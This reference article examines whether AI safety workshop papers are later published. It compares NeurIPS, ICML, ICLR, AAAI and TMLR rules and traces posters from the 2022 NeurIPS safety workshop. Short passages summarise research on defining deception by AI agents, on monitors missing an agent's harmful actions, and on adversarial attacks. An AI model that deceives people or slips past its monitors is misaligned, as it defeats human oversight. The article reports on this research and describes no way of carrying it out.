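# Whether Machine Learning Safety Workshop Papers Are Later Published at Main Conferences or in Journals

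## What is a safety workshop paper, and what counts as later publication?

A safety workshop paper is a paper, usually a short one, that a workshop on AI safety has accepted for presentation. The workshop is a meeting, usually one day long, held alongside a large machine learning conference, with its own organisers and reviewers. Acceptance usually does not count as formal publication. The authors can still submit the work to the main conference or a journal, only post it online, or drop it. There appears to be no published count of how often each of these happens to safety papers, and making one requires first deciding what counts as "published", because the field has several grades of publication.

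### How machine learning research gets published

In machine learning, conferences have most of the prestige that journals have in other sciences. The three main general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a main track, whose fully reviewed papers become the conference's official publications. Typically, three or four reviewers assess a full-length paper without knowing who wrote it, the authors respond, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and responses. The three conferences accept roughly 20 to 30 per cent of submissions. Machine learning papers also appear in journals and at respected conferences in neighbouring fields such as computer vision and natural language processing.

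Workshops run alongside a conference's main track. NeurIPS's preliminary list for 2026 had 48 workshops in Sydney, one of the conference's three sites. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes a workshop as an informal place to discuss work in progress, lasting seven to nine hours. It asks organisers to find enough reviewers for three reviews per paper, which is close to the main track's number. Workshops differ from the main track more in how long reviewing takes and what organisers are looking for. The suggested calendar for 2026 leaves one month between submission and decision. TSRML's *Call for Papers*, for a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, allowed 18 days and recommended at most six pages. ICLR encourages its 2026 workshops to open a track for "tiny or short" papers, meaning work that would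 not fill a conference paper.

Workshops have no common standard for acceptance. In an extreme case, the organisers of New in ML, a workshop for newcomers at ICML 2025 that was not about safety, promised to accept every submission except blank pages and similar non-entries. This lack of a common standard is much of the reason why a main-track acceptance counts for more in a career. A professor reading an application knows roughly how hard it is to get into the NeurIPS main track but has no such benchmark for a workshop, and will notice if a CV blurs the two. Citation habits also favour conference papers. Jagielski's *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, a note on the norms of machine learning privacy and security research, advises that citing the conference version of a paper is always safe, while some colleagues object strongly to citing versions on arXiv.

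arXiv is the website where most machine learning authors post papers before, during or without formal review. It has moderators but no peer reviewers. OpenReview, where most machine learning venues handle submissions, often shows the papers and their reviews to the public as well; NeurIPS now requires every workshop that takes contributions to use it. Safety researchers also post work on forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where other users comment and vote.

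### Archival and non-archival

An archival venue publishes a paper in official proceedings or a journal, and the same work normally cannot then appear at another archival venue. At a non-archival venue, authors present the paper and perhaps post it, but it does not count as a formal publication. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, according to Zamzmi and colleagues, and each workshop's organisers decide whether to post the accepted papers. TSRML posted its papers on the workshop website and let authors submit them elsewhere if the other venue allowed it.

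Natural language processing has a different custom. *Workshops and mini conferences* (2016), a post on a blog about that field, contrasts NeurIPS workshops with those of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose papers go into the association's permanent anthology. The post objects that compulsory archiving tends to fill a workshop with papers whose authors have given up on the main conference. This is one researcher's opinion, offered without data, but the incentive is clear enough, and it makes comparing rates of later publication between workshops risky. An archival workshop could have a low rate simply because authors with higher hopes for a paper sent it elsewhere.

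Some safety workshops are hard to classify as archival or non-archival. In the call for papers for *SafeAI 2022*, a two-day workshop at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the organisers announced proceedings on CEUR-WS, an online series for workshop papers. They called the series archival only "in the sense that a paper cannot be removed once it's published", compared it to arXiv, and let authors opt out. Two papers from the same workshop can therefore have different formal standing. The organisers also invited proposals for talks without papers, which a count of workshop papers has to exclude.

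### The 2022 NeurIPS workshop

A safety workshop is one whose call for papers names the safety, alignment or trustworthiness of AI systems as its subject. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes an early safety workshop, which Krakovna co-organised in the first year that ICLR held topic-based workshops. One of its main goals was to bring together researchers working on near-term safety and those working on long-term safety.

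Three years later, Victoria Krakovna organised a larger meeting with Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* justifies the meeting by arguing that as machine learning becomes more capable and widespread, long-term risks and rare but severe ones matter more, and researchers should work on them in advance. The meeting's stated aim was to bring people from across machine learning together on four topics.

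Robustness means building systems that withstand adversaries and highly unusual situations. One poster on this topic reported an attack on KataGo, a Go program. The attacking program won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to be near-superhuman. Human amateurs could still beat the attacking program easily. It won against KataGo by getting it to end games too early.

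Monitoring covers detecting anomalies, malicious use and unintended model functions. It includes research on the internal workings of models. For example, one poster traced how the language model GPT-2 small identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object, and attributed the behaviour to 28 of the model's components, called attention heads.

The organisers define alignment as building models that represent and safely optimise hard-to-specify human values. In a poster, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one proposal in this area. They gave participants arguments for two competing answers to a hard reading question, followed by counter-arguments, and found that participants did about as well without any of these arguments.

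Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce wider risks in how people handle machine learning systems, such as cyberattacks. A review of how the developers of over 100 malware detectors evaluated them could fit in this category.

The seven-hour workshop took place online on 9 December 2022, with six invited talks, a panel and two 45-minute poster sessions. The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk. The programme lists 133 posters, so seeing them all during the scheduled sessions would have meant spending about 40 seconds on each.

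Those 133 papers are a cohort, meaning the papers that one workshop accepted in one year, and their topics vary widely. About thirty of the titles contain "adversarial" or a variant of it, mostly in work on inputs that fool a classifier. Five contain some form of "align", but titles are a crude guide, since many alignment papers don't use the word. The list also includes a paper on anomaly detection for particle accelerators and one on estimating the effects of medical and other treatments. Readers who found either at another venue would probably not call it safety research. Any publication rate for this cohort therefore largely reflects ordinary robustness research, which has been accepted in the main tracks for years. It may be a poor guide to how often papers on other topics, such as deceptive agents, are later published.

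The papers also differed in how finished they were. Maxime Heuillet and Audrey Durand described their results on tracking a system's exposure to risk as preliminary. Aidan Kierans and colleagues proposed a way to measure misalignment between agents and left thorough verification for later. Two other papers seemed closer to finished work. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues reported comprehensive ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) for their measure of uncertainty in language models, and Nabeel Hingun and colleagues presented a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs.

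### Five outcomes

A workshop paper can end up in one of five places:

1. the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR;
2. another archival conference, or a journal;
3. archival workshop proceedings;
4. arXiv or a forum only;
5. nowhere that a search can find, apart from the workshop's own page or its OpenReview entry.

A paper with several versions is counted under the first outcome that fits, so a paper on arXiv and at ICML counts as an ICML paper. Outcomes 1 and 2 count as later publication, which means that the same work appeared in an archival venue other than a workshop after the workshop accepted it, even if it has a new title or more experiments. Papers in outcomes 4 and 5 are workshop-only. Papers in archival workshop proceedings belong to neither group, because they have a formal record but have not passed the fuller review of a conference or journal.

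A recent arXiv rule moved the boundary between outcomes 4 and 5 for conceptual papers. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog, announced that the computer science section would take review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. The Decoder, an AI news site, attributed the change to a flood of review articles probably written by language models, and noted that ordinary research papers are unaffected. The 2022 cohort had three years to post before the rule was announced. In more recent cohorts, a conceptual safety paper that no conference accepts may appear only on a forum, and will look more abandoned than a similar paper from 2022.

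### Matching a workshop paper to a later one

To place a paper in one of the five outcomes, someone has to search for later versions, but searching by title is unreliable because the title may change. "Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs" states a result, so the authors would have to retitle the paper if they got a stronger result. "Steering Large Language Models using APE" abbreviates the name of its method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, and a longer version could spell out the acronym or drop it.

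Searching by author works better unless one person has several similar papers. Ezgi Korkmaz is the sole author of five of the 133 posters. Two of them compare the robustness of programs that learned Atari games by imitation or from inferred rewards with that of ordinary reinforcement learning programs. A later conference paper could combine both posters or extend only one, and a reader would have to compare the experiments to tell which. Edgar Jatho, Shalaleh Rismani and Joshua Kroll wrote two posters that apply the same safety engineering method to machine learning. One applies it to the databases that US states use to monitor prescription drugs, and the other, written with four more colleagues, reports interviews with 30 practitioners. These look like two separate papers, though a journal article might well combine them.

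It makes sense to count by workshop paper. If two workshop papers are merged into one article, both count as published, and if one grows into two conference papers, it counts once. The later paper must contain the workshop paper's central result, so a follow-up that cites it but is about a new question does not qualify. Careful people will disagree about some borderline cases.

A count made a year after a workshop would miss many papers that take longer to publish. Jagielski mentions a 2020 workshop paper of his whose full version was still not online when he wrote. The 2022 cohort has had almost four years, so a count made now should include most of its slow papers.

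A checked match is good evidence that a paper was later published, but failure to find a match is much weaker evidence that it was not. Suppose that 80 of the 133 papers reached an archival venue and a careful search finds 90 per cent of those. The count will be 72, or 54 per cent of all the papers, when the true share is 60 per cent. If false matches are rare, the count of later publications is therefore a minimum, and the count of workshop-only papers is a maximum.

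### Coming first, and helping

Even a perfect count of later publications would not show whether the workshop contributed to them. Jagielski describes three common patterns. Most often, people take preliminary work to a workshop and later take a full version to a conference. Some submit only to a workshop. Others send a workshop a shortened version of a paper that a conference is already reviewing or has accepted, often to reach a particular community.

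A workshop paper may be a shortened version of a paper already under review at a conference. If the workshop takes place in December and the conference accepts the full paper in January, a count of later publications would include it, even though the full paper existed before the workshop. To find out whether the workshop came first, one has to compare the submission dates for each venue, or use the date of the first arXiv version, rather than compare the publication dates.

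We cannot tell from dates whether the workshop helped. Authors who take early work to a workshop and publish it a year later may have used the reviewers' comments, or they may have carried on as planned. Nine in ten of a workshop's papers could reach a main track without the workshop having improved any of them, if its reviewers were good at picking papers that would have been accepted anyway. Estimating the workshop's effect requires a comparison group, such as similar papers that were never presented at a workshop, or papers that the same workshop narrowly rejected.

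## Which rules govern publishing a paper after a workshop?

The field's main venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the AAAI conference and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, or TMLR) all allow authors to submit a paper they have presented at a non-archival safety workshop. The conferences also allow dual submission, in which a workshop reviews the same paper at the same time. Problems arise mostly when the workshop publishes proceedings or the paper is a position paper.

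### What workshops accept

Authors first have to follow the workshop's own rules, some of which the host conference sets. All workshop papers at NeurIPS 2026 are non-archival, and Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that workshops are not a venue for work already published at conferences in machine learning or related fields. Work from the NeurIPS main track should not appear at a workshop, even in an invited talk, and organisers have to explain in their proposals how they will discourage finished work. Authors can therefore submit a paper to a workshop while it is under review at the main track, but they should withdraw it from the workshop if the main track accepts it.

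ICLR is more lenient. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, asks only that workshops not "primarily" be a venue for published work. It lets each workshop decide whether to be archival and asks organisers to announce the decision. An ICLR workshop may therefore include a few papers already published at a main conference, which a count of later publication has to exclude. But ICLR workshop papers are easier to count because organisers must put every accepted paper on OpenReview, whereas NeurIPS lets organisers decide whether to do so.

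ICML's 2026 call for workshops has no rule on archival status or on published work. It warns that a proposal on "AI Safety" probably won't stand out, and recommends a narrower topic.

Workshop organisers also set their own rules. In 2022, TSRML allowed dual submission with conferences and other workshops. It accepted papers that partly overlapped with the authors' recent publications, but not papers already presented at the NeurIPS main conference or other machine learning conferences. Because the same paper could appear at two workshops, anyone combining counts from several workshops has to check for duplicates.

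A recent example comes from a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring subject that studies how models work internally. The announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), describes the workshop as non-archival and therefore welcomes work at any stage.

### Submitting the paper to a main track or journal

ICML bars papers that are identical or substantially similar to work their authors have published, or have under review, at another conference or a journal. It exempts work presented at workshops "without published proceedings", even if the presentation takes place while ICML is reviewing the paper. ICML can reject papers that break the rule or remove them from the proceedings.

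ICLR's 2027 policy is nearly the same. It exempts papers already presented at workshops, which it defines as "venues that do not have publication proceedings". It doesn't mention workshops held during the review period, but this probably doesn't matter because the ban on parallel submission applies only to conferences and journals.

The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) explicitly allows dual submission to non-archival workshops. NeurIPS treats any other archival submission by an overlapping group of authors as prior work, and may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental. Papers that break the policy can be desk-rejected (rejected without a full review) at any stage of the process. To preserve anonymity, reviewers who recognise a paper from a workshop must not mention the workshop version in their review, so a workshop acceptance can't openly count in a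 paper's favour at the main track.

AAAI does not accept papers that are under review or published at another archival conference or journal, but it allows preprints and non-archival workshop papers. Its blind-review rules allow a preliminary version with the authors' names on it to appear at any workshop without archival proceedings.

TMLR is stricter than many journals about reuse. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* prohibit expanded versions of conference papers and any reuse of text, figures or results from a paper at another archival, peer-reviewed venue. But authors may reuse work from a venue whose organisers have "publicly declared, in writing" that it is non-archival. A sentence on the workshop's website would meet this requirement.

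TMLR suits workshop papers well in other ways. Authors can submit at any time of year, and a decision usually takes about nine weeks, according to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The editors accept papers with well-supported claims even if the contribution is modest, so a sound result that a conference reviewer might call too minor has a fair chance. Some TMLR authors can also present their papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR through a joint track. These remain journal papers, so they belong under outcome 2, not outcome 1.

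Submission limits can also delay a workshop paper's publication. At ICLR 2027, an author may have at most one submission where none of the authors has published at a recognised venue. Recognised venues include the large conferences, TMLR and several other journals, but not workshops. Two newcomers who wrote three safety workshop papers together can therefore send only one of them to ICLR that year; if they send all three, ICLR will reject two at random. The limit may affect safety workshops more than most if they attract many newcomers, though ICLR gives no figures by subject. AAAI allows ten papers per author, not counting submissions to its AI Alignment track.

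The conferences also differ in whether they make rejected papers public. ICLR keeps every submission public, with the authors' names, even if it rejects the paper or the authors withdraw it. NeurIPS and ICML make a rejected paper public only if its authors agree. A search can therefore often show that a workshop-only paper was submitted to ICLR, but it can't rule out a submission to NeurIPS.

### If the workshop has proceedings

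Once a workshop publishes a paper in proceedings, the exemptions above no longer apply. ICML and ICLR can reject a substantially similar paper as already published. NeurIPS would compare the new paper with the old one as prior work, so a real extension could still be accepted. TMLR would refuse any paper that reuses the published results. Its editors suggest sending extended versions of published work to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

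Many authors can avoid the problem because some workshops make the proceedings optional. Under the *submission guidelines* of one AAAI 2026 workshop, authors with original work can choose whether to appear in a Springer volume. Those who want to publish at a conference later should decline. SafeAI 2022 similarly let authors opt out of CEUR-WS. A paper that stayed in had an unclear status, because the organisers considered the series archival only in a weak sense, but ICML and ICLR ask whether a workshop has proceedings, which SafeAI did. An author in doubt would do best to ask the programme chairs before submitting.

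### The same paper at a NeurIPS workshop and at ICLR

The dates for autumn 2026 make it easy to send one paper to both a NeurIPS workshop and the ICLR main track.

| Date | NeurIPS 2026 workshops | ICLR 2027 main track |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | suggested submission deadline | |
| 18 September | | abstract deadline |
| 25 September | | full paper deadline |
| 29 September | last day to notify authors | |
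| 5 November | | release of reviews |
| 18 November | | end of authors' discussion with reviewers |
| 11–13 December | workshops | |
| 16 December | | final decisions |

The ICLR dates come from ICLR's call for papers, and the submission deadlines there match those on ICLR's home page. The author guidelines list earlier dates, with papers due on 16 September.

Individual workshops follow the suggested calendar. AI-Native Academia, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on academic publishing rather than safety, set its deadline for 29 August and notification for 29 September. Its longer track takes papers of up to nine pages, which is also ICLR's limit for the main text at submission. An author could send a nine-page paper to the workshop in August, then reformat it and send it to ICLR four weeks later.

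An author who does this gets little feedback from the workshop in time for ICLR. Organisers may notify authors as late as 29 September, four days after ICLR's deadline. Authors can still use any comments from the workshop's reviewers in the revision that ICLR allows in November, but not conversations at the poster, because the workshops start more than three weeks after the revision window closes. ICLR announces its decisions three days after the last workshop. If it accepts the paper, the paper will be published after the workshop, even though the authors submitted the full version in September.

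The same thing can happen next spring. ICML lists 22 January 2027 as its paper deadline and 3 May as its decision date. ICLR suggests a submission deadline of 1 February for its 2027 workshops, which it will hold on the last two days of April. A paper could be submitted to ICML, submitted to an ICLR workshop ten days later, and presented there just before ICML decides.

Authors who want to use the workshop's feedback can wait and submit to ICML. Someone who presents early work in Sydney on 11 December has six weeks to revise it, which is enough time to fix an analysis or rewrite an introduction, but probably not to run a large new experiment.

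Combining a workshop with AAAI is also possible but leaves fewer options if AAAI rejects the paper. AAAI's papers were due on 28 July 2026, a month before the suggested workshop deadline, and it sent its first rejections on 24 September. That was one day before ICLR's paper deadline but six days after its abstract deadline, so an author who waited for AAAI's decision missed ICLR and had to look to ICML or TMLR. AAAI will announce its decisions on the remaining papers on 30 November, before the NeurIPS workshops. A paper accepted then will not yet have appeared in print, so NeurIPS's bar on published work doesn't clearly apply, though organisers who want only unfinished work might object.

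### arXiv and papers without new results

Researchers can post ordinary research papers on arXiv before the workshop, during review or after a rejection, and none of the five venues prohibits this. But arXiv's October 2025 rule requires position papers and surveys in computer science to be accepted by a journal or conference first. Workshop review generally doesn't meet this requirement, even if the workshop obtains three reviews per paper.

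arXiv had never formally listed either type among the content it accepts. The Decoder reports that moderators used to admit them at their discretion, and that papers submitted without proof of acceptance will now probably be rejected. 404 Media likewise describes the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. An author with a position paper therefore has less reason to complain than it might seem, but has still lost an option that many relied on.

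For these authors an arXiv version can come only after acceptance, when readers may have less need of one.

Researchers can still post their papers elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the change by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their position papers and surveys there. It gives each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. Only people at Stanford can use it, and an independent safety researcher may have no comparable repository. Forums such as LessWrong are open to far more people, but a forum post has no formal standing.

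### Two papers from one workshop

Suppose a safety workshop at NeurIPS 2026 accepts two papers on 29 September. The first is empirical and measures how often a monitoring program misses harmful actions by an AI agent. The second is a position paper that argues AI companies should publish such miss rates. Neither has appeared elsewhere.

The empirical paper is the easier case, and presenting it at the workshop does not rule out any of its routes to publication. It can go on arXiv the same day. If it was also submitted to ICLR by the 25 September deadline, it will get reviews on 5 November, be presented at the workshop in December and get a decision by 16 December. If ICLR rejects it, it counts as non-archival again and can go to ICML by 22 January or to TMLR at any time. A TMLR submission just before Christmas would probably get an answer by late February or early March. If the paper missed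 the ICLR deadline, it can first be revised using the workshop's comments and then sent to ICML or TMLR.

The position paper can't be posted on arXiv yet. The workshop's organisers may choose to put it on OpenReview, and the authors can publish it on a forum. TMLR's list of suitable papers includes surveys but not position papers. A survey from the same workshop could go to TMLR and, once accepted, to arXiv, but this paper needs a conference that accepts position papers.

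ICML ran a track for position papers in 2026. According to its call, accepted papers enter the conference proceedings, and most main-track policies apply, including the exemption for non-archival workshops. Reviewers judge whether the position is compelling and deserves a wider hearing, and they don't have to agree with it. The paper would need a title beginning with "Position:" and a section on credible opposing views, which in this case might discuss whether published miss rates would help attackers.

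ICML hasn't yet published its 2027 call. In 2026, position papers had the same deadline as main-track papers. If that holds, the position paper would be due by 22 January, with a decision in early May. It could then go on arXiv with proof of acceptance, about seven months later than the empirical paper could.

If ICML rejected the paper, NeurIPS would be the obvious next choice, provided it runs its position paper track again. In 2026 NeurIPS required position papers to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing. The organisers also moved the track to the same timetable as the other tracks after complaints about the previous year, when late decisions made authors miss deadlines elsewhere.

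A position paper that both conferences reject will normally stay on the workshop's page, a forum or a repository other than arXiv, whereas an empirical paper with as many rejections could still be on arXiv.

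## What happened to papers from the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop?

By this reference's own count, at least ten of the first 30 posters on the workshop's page later appeared at an archival conference or in a journal. Two more have successors that may count as the same work, and one seems to have stayed on arXiv. The other 17 have not been checked yet. The share with an archival version is therefore between 33 per cent and nearly 100 per cent, and seems likely to be at least half.

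### How the trace worked

The sample is the first 30 of the 133 posters that Hendrycks and colleagues list on the workshop's NeurIPS page, from "Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization" to "Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games". The plan was to search for each poster by title, then by its authors and the main terms of its abstract, and to assign it one of the five outcomes.

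Papers were judged to be the same work by comparing their author lists and abstracts, not their full texts. This is enough when the abstracts are nearly identical, but two of the matches are doubtful because the authors rewrote the abstract.

The search covered 13 posters, mostly ones that seemed likely to have a later version, and found later versions of 12. That 92 per cent reflects how the posters were chosen, so it is not a reliable estimate of the workshop's publication rate.

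### Papers that kept their titles

Six of the ten firm matches have the same title in both places, which made them easy to find. One is *CUDA*, by Ahn, Ko and Yun, which proposes a way to decide how strongly to alter the training images of each class when an image classifier has many examples of some classes and few of others. ICLR accepted it for its 2023 main track and labelled it a "top 25% paper". The two abstracts differ slightly, in that the workshop's names one test dataset and the version that Ahn (2023) posted on arXiv names three.

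*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* also appeared at ICLR 2023. Safe reinforcement learning trains a program to maximize reward within safety limits. The paper shows that the best solutions to many such problems fail when an attacker tampers with what the program observes. It proposes two attacks, one that increases safety violations and one that increases reward.

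The AAAI conference published *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from how they behave, which requires an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. People don't fit the standard assumptions, so the paper works out mathematically how far behaviour can depart from each one before the inferences go wrong.

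*Improving Zero-Shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-Modal Models* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) appeared at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. It covers models that match images to text. These models often had the right label among their top five guesses but not in first place. In some cases, top-five accuracy was more than 25 percentage points higher than top-one accuracy. Ge, Ren and colleagues traced many of the failures to ambiguous text prompts.

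The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a smaller conference with its own proceedings, accepted *Bandits with costly reward observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers how a program should divide its effort between trying new options and using known ones when it must pay for feedback, such as a person's rating of how well it did.

The sixth paper, *Exploring Transformer Backbones for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), appeared in the journal TMLR. Its place at a safety workshop was not obvious, though its abstract mentions a use closer to safety, auditing language models.

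### Papers that changed their titles

The other four firm matches have new titles, so a search by title alone would have missed them. "Constraining Low-level Representations to Define Effective Confidence Scores" was published at ICLR 2023 as *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Monteiro, Rodriguez Lopez and colleagues, 2023). Both versions have the same five authors and address neural networks that are confidently wrong, especially on data unlike their training data. The workshop version gives each class a fixed code and trains the network's internal activity to match it, so a poor match signals an unreliable prediction.

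"Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning" is a theoretical paper about classifiers that must stay correct when someone alters their inputs. A learning method is "proper" if the classifier it produces always comes from the class under study. Earlier work had shown that some fairly simple classes have no proper method if the classifier must withstand every allowed alteration. The workshop paper proved that some still have none if the classifier only has to withstand most alterations. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023), published in the NeurIPS main track, extends this work by describing a family of weaker requirements for which proper learning works with about as many examples as ordinary learning needs.

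"The Reward Hypothesis is False" appeared at UAI in 2023 under a milder title, *On the limitations of Markovian rewards*. The reward hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising a running total of a single numerical reward. Both versions examine tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, a class that the workshop paper introduced. According to the abstracts, the UAI version gives exact conditions for when ordinary rewards suffice for all three types of task, while the workshop version gives them only for tasks with several objectives.

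The last poster in the sample, *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, 2022), proposed a formal definition of deception by AI agents. A three-page version of the work, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The NeurIPS main track later published the successor, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023), as a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers. The successor has three more authors than the poster and adds experiments with language models. The poster counts as outcome 1.

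An automated search is likely to have trouble with names as well as titles. Pau Rodriguez at the workshop is listed as Pau Rodriguez Lopez at ICLR, and Aaron Tucker is listed with a middle initial at UAI but not at the workshop. The CVPR paper lists its nine authors in a different order from its workshop version. A program that required identical author lists would have rejected all three matches, which a person can immediately recognize as correct.

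### Two doubtful matches and one missing version

Maxime Heuillet and Audrey Durand's poster on tracking a system's exposure to risk probably became an ICML 2024 paper, *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024). Both use partial monitoring, a mathematical framework for making decisions when feedback reveals only part of what happened. The paper also covers decisions that depend on side information. Tracking risk was the poster's main subject but is only an example in the paper, which applies the method to monitoring the error rate of a classifier in use. The central result of both seems to be a randomised version of an existing algorithm, which is a good reason to count them as a match.

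The second doubtful match is harder to defend. Konstantinos Pitas and Julyan Arbel wrote both papers, and both are about "cold posteriors". Some neural networks represent their uncertainty as a spread over many possible settings, and artificially narrowing that spread often improves their predictions. A number called the temperature controls the narrowing. The workshop paper, *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, points out that certain mathematical bounds on error already contain a temperature. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, published at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning (ACML), reports experiments in which better-calibrated confidence came with lower accuracy, and argues that the temperature does more than correct a badly specified model. The papers share a subject and some of the mathematics, but the main argument has changed, so a stricter reader could fairly call the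 second a follow-up.

The search found no archival version of the first poster, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022). The paper considers an AI agent that will learn its true objective only later. It shows that the agent should balance its current, imperfect objective against its ability to achieve a range of other goals in future, and tests the idea in two small grid worlds. The paper has been on arXiv since June 2022, so it belongs under outcome 4 for now, though a single search is weak evidence that no later version exists.

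The table gives the result for all 30 papers. "Not traced" means that the search has not yet covered that paper, so it may have been published elsewhere after the workshop.

| No. | Title at the workshop | Outcome | Venue and year | Submitted there before the workshop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization | 4 (provisional) | arXiv, 2022 | – |
| 2 | Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning | not traced | – | – |
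| 3 | Investigating causal understanding in LLMs | not traced | – | – |
| 4 | Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target | not traced | – | – |
| 5 | Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces | not traced | – | – |
| 6 | Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning | 1 | NeurIPS 2023 | no |
| 7 | Multiple Remote Adversarial Patches | not traced | – | – |
| 8 | Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 2 | AAAI 2023 | probably |
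| 9 | Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter | not traced | – | – |
| 10 | Tracking the Risk of Machine Learning Systems with Partial Monitoring | 1 (doubtful) | ICML 2024 | no |
| 11 | The Reward Hypothesis is False | 2 | UAI 2023 | probably not |
| 12 | Training Time Adversarial Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning | not traced | – | – |
| 13 | Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency | not traced | – | – |
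| 14 | CUDA | 1 | ICLR 2023 | yes |
| 15 | Certified defences hurt generalisation | not traced | – | – |
| 16 | Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning | not traced | – | – |
| 17 | Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity | not traced | – | – |
| 18 | Constraining Low-level Representations to Define Effective Confidence Scores | 1 | ICLR 2023 | yes |
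| 19 | On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations | 1 | ICLR 2023 | yes |
| 20 | Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models | 2 | CVPR 2023 | probably |
| 21 | Disclosing the Biases in Large Language Models via Reward Structured Questions | not traced | – | – |
| 22 | Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks | not traced | – | – |
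| 23 | Exploring Transformer Backbones for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation | 2 | TMLR 2023 | unclear |
| 24 | Bandits with Costly Reward Observations | 2 | UAI 2023 | probably not |
| 25 | RobustAugMix | not traced | – | – |
| 26 | Pre-training Robust Feature Extractor Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks | not traced | – | – |
| 27 | MoAT: Meta-Evaluation of Anti-Malware Trustworthiness | not traced | – | – |
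| 28 | Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes | 2 (doubtful) | ACML 2023 | probably not |
| 29 | How Sure to Be Safe? | not traced | – | – |
| 30 | Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games | 1 | NeurIPS 2023 | no |

### Before or after the workshop

About half of the firm matches were probably already under review elsewhere, or even accepted, when the workshop took place on 9 December 2022.

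The evidence for submission before the workshop is strongest for the three ICLR papers. ICLR has one main-track deadline a year, so evidence that the deadline preceded the workshop applies to all three. When Ahn posted "CUDA" on arXiv on 10 February 2023, nine weeks after the workshop, the entry already described it as an ICLR spotlight. ICLR has allowed almost twelve weeks between the paper deadline and final decisions for its 2027 conference. Unless it worked much faster in 2023, the deadline had passed before the workshop. The arXiv dates of the other two papers are consistent with an autumn deadline. Monteiro uploaded a revised version of one on 29 September 2022, and Liu (2022) uploaded a revised version of the other, on safe reinforcement learning, on 3 October.

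The evidence for the AAAI and CVPR papers comes from the conferences' usual schedules. If AAAI announced its decisions at the end of November, as it does now, it had accepted Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* before the workshop met. The paper first appeared on arXiv on 6 December, which is consistent with that timing. CVPR meets in June and normally takes submissions in November, and Ge and colleagues' *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* first appeared on arXiv on 4 December.

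The two NeurIPS 2023 papers must have gone to the main track after the workshop, since NeurIPS takes submissions in spring. The two UAI papers probably also went to UAI after the workshop, since it usually takes submissions early in the year for a summer conference. AAMAS usually has an autumn deadline, so the three-page version of the deception paper may have been under review there when Ward presented the poster.

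Zhang and colleagues could have submitted the journal paper to TMLR before or after the workshop, because TMLR accepts submissions all year. They posted five versions on arXiv between 2 February and 17 October 2022, so they had a developed paper well before the workshop, but those dates don't show when they submitted it to TMLR.

Of the ten firm matches, five were submitted to an archival venue before the workshop, four were submitted after it, and one is unclear. Both doubtful matches would fall after it. Counting only papers submitted after the workshop therefore gives a minimum of four in 30, instead of ten.

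The date of a paper's first arXiv version is a poor substitute for its submission date. Raman and colleagues put their paper on arXiv on 10 November 2022, a month before the workshop, and revised it four times by 25 May 2023. The November version may have been little more than the workshop paper. The arXiv date suggests that the full paper came first, even though the workshop paper was submitted earlier.

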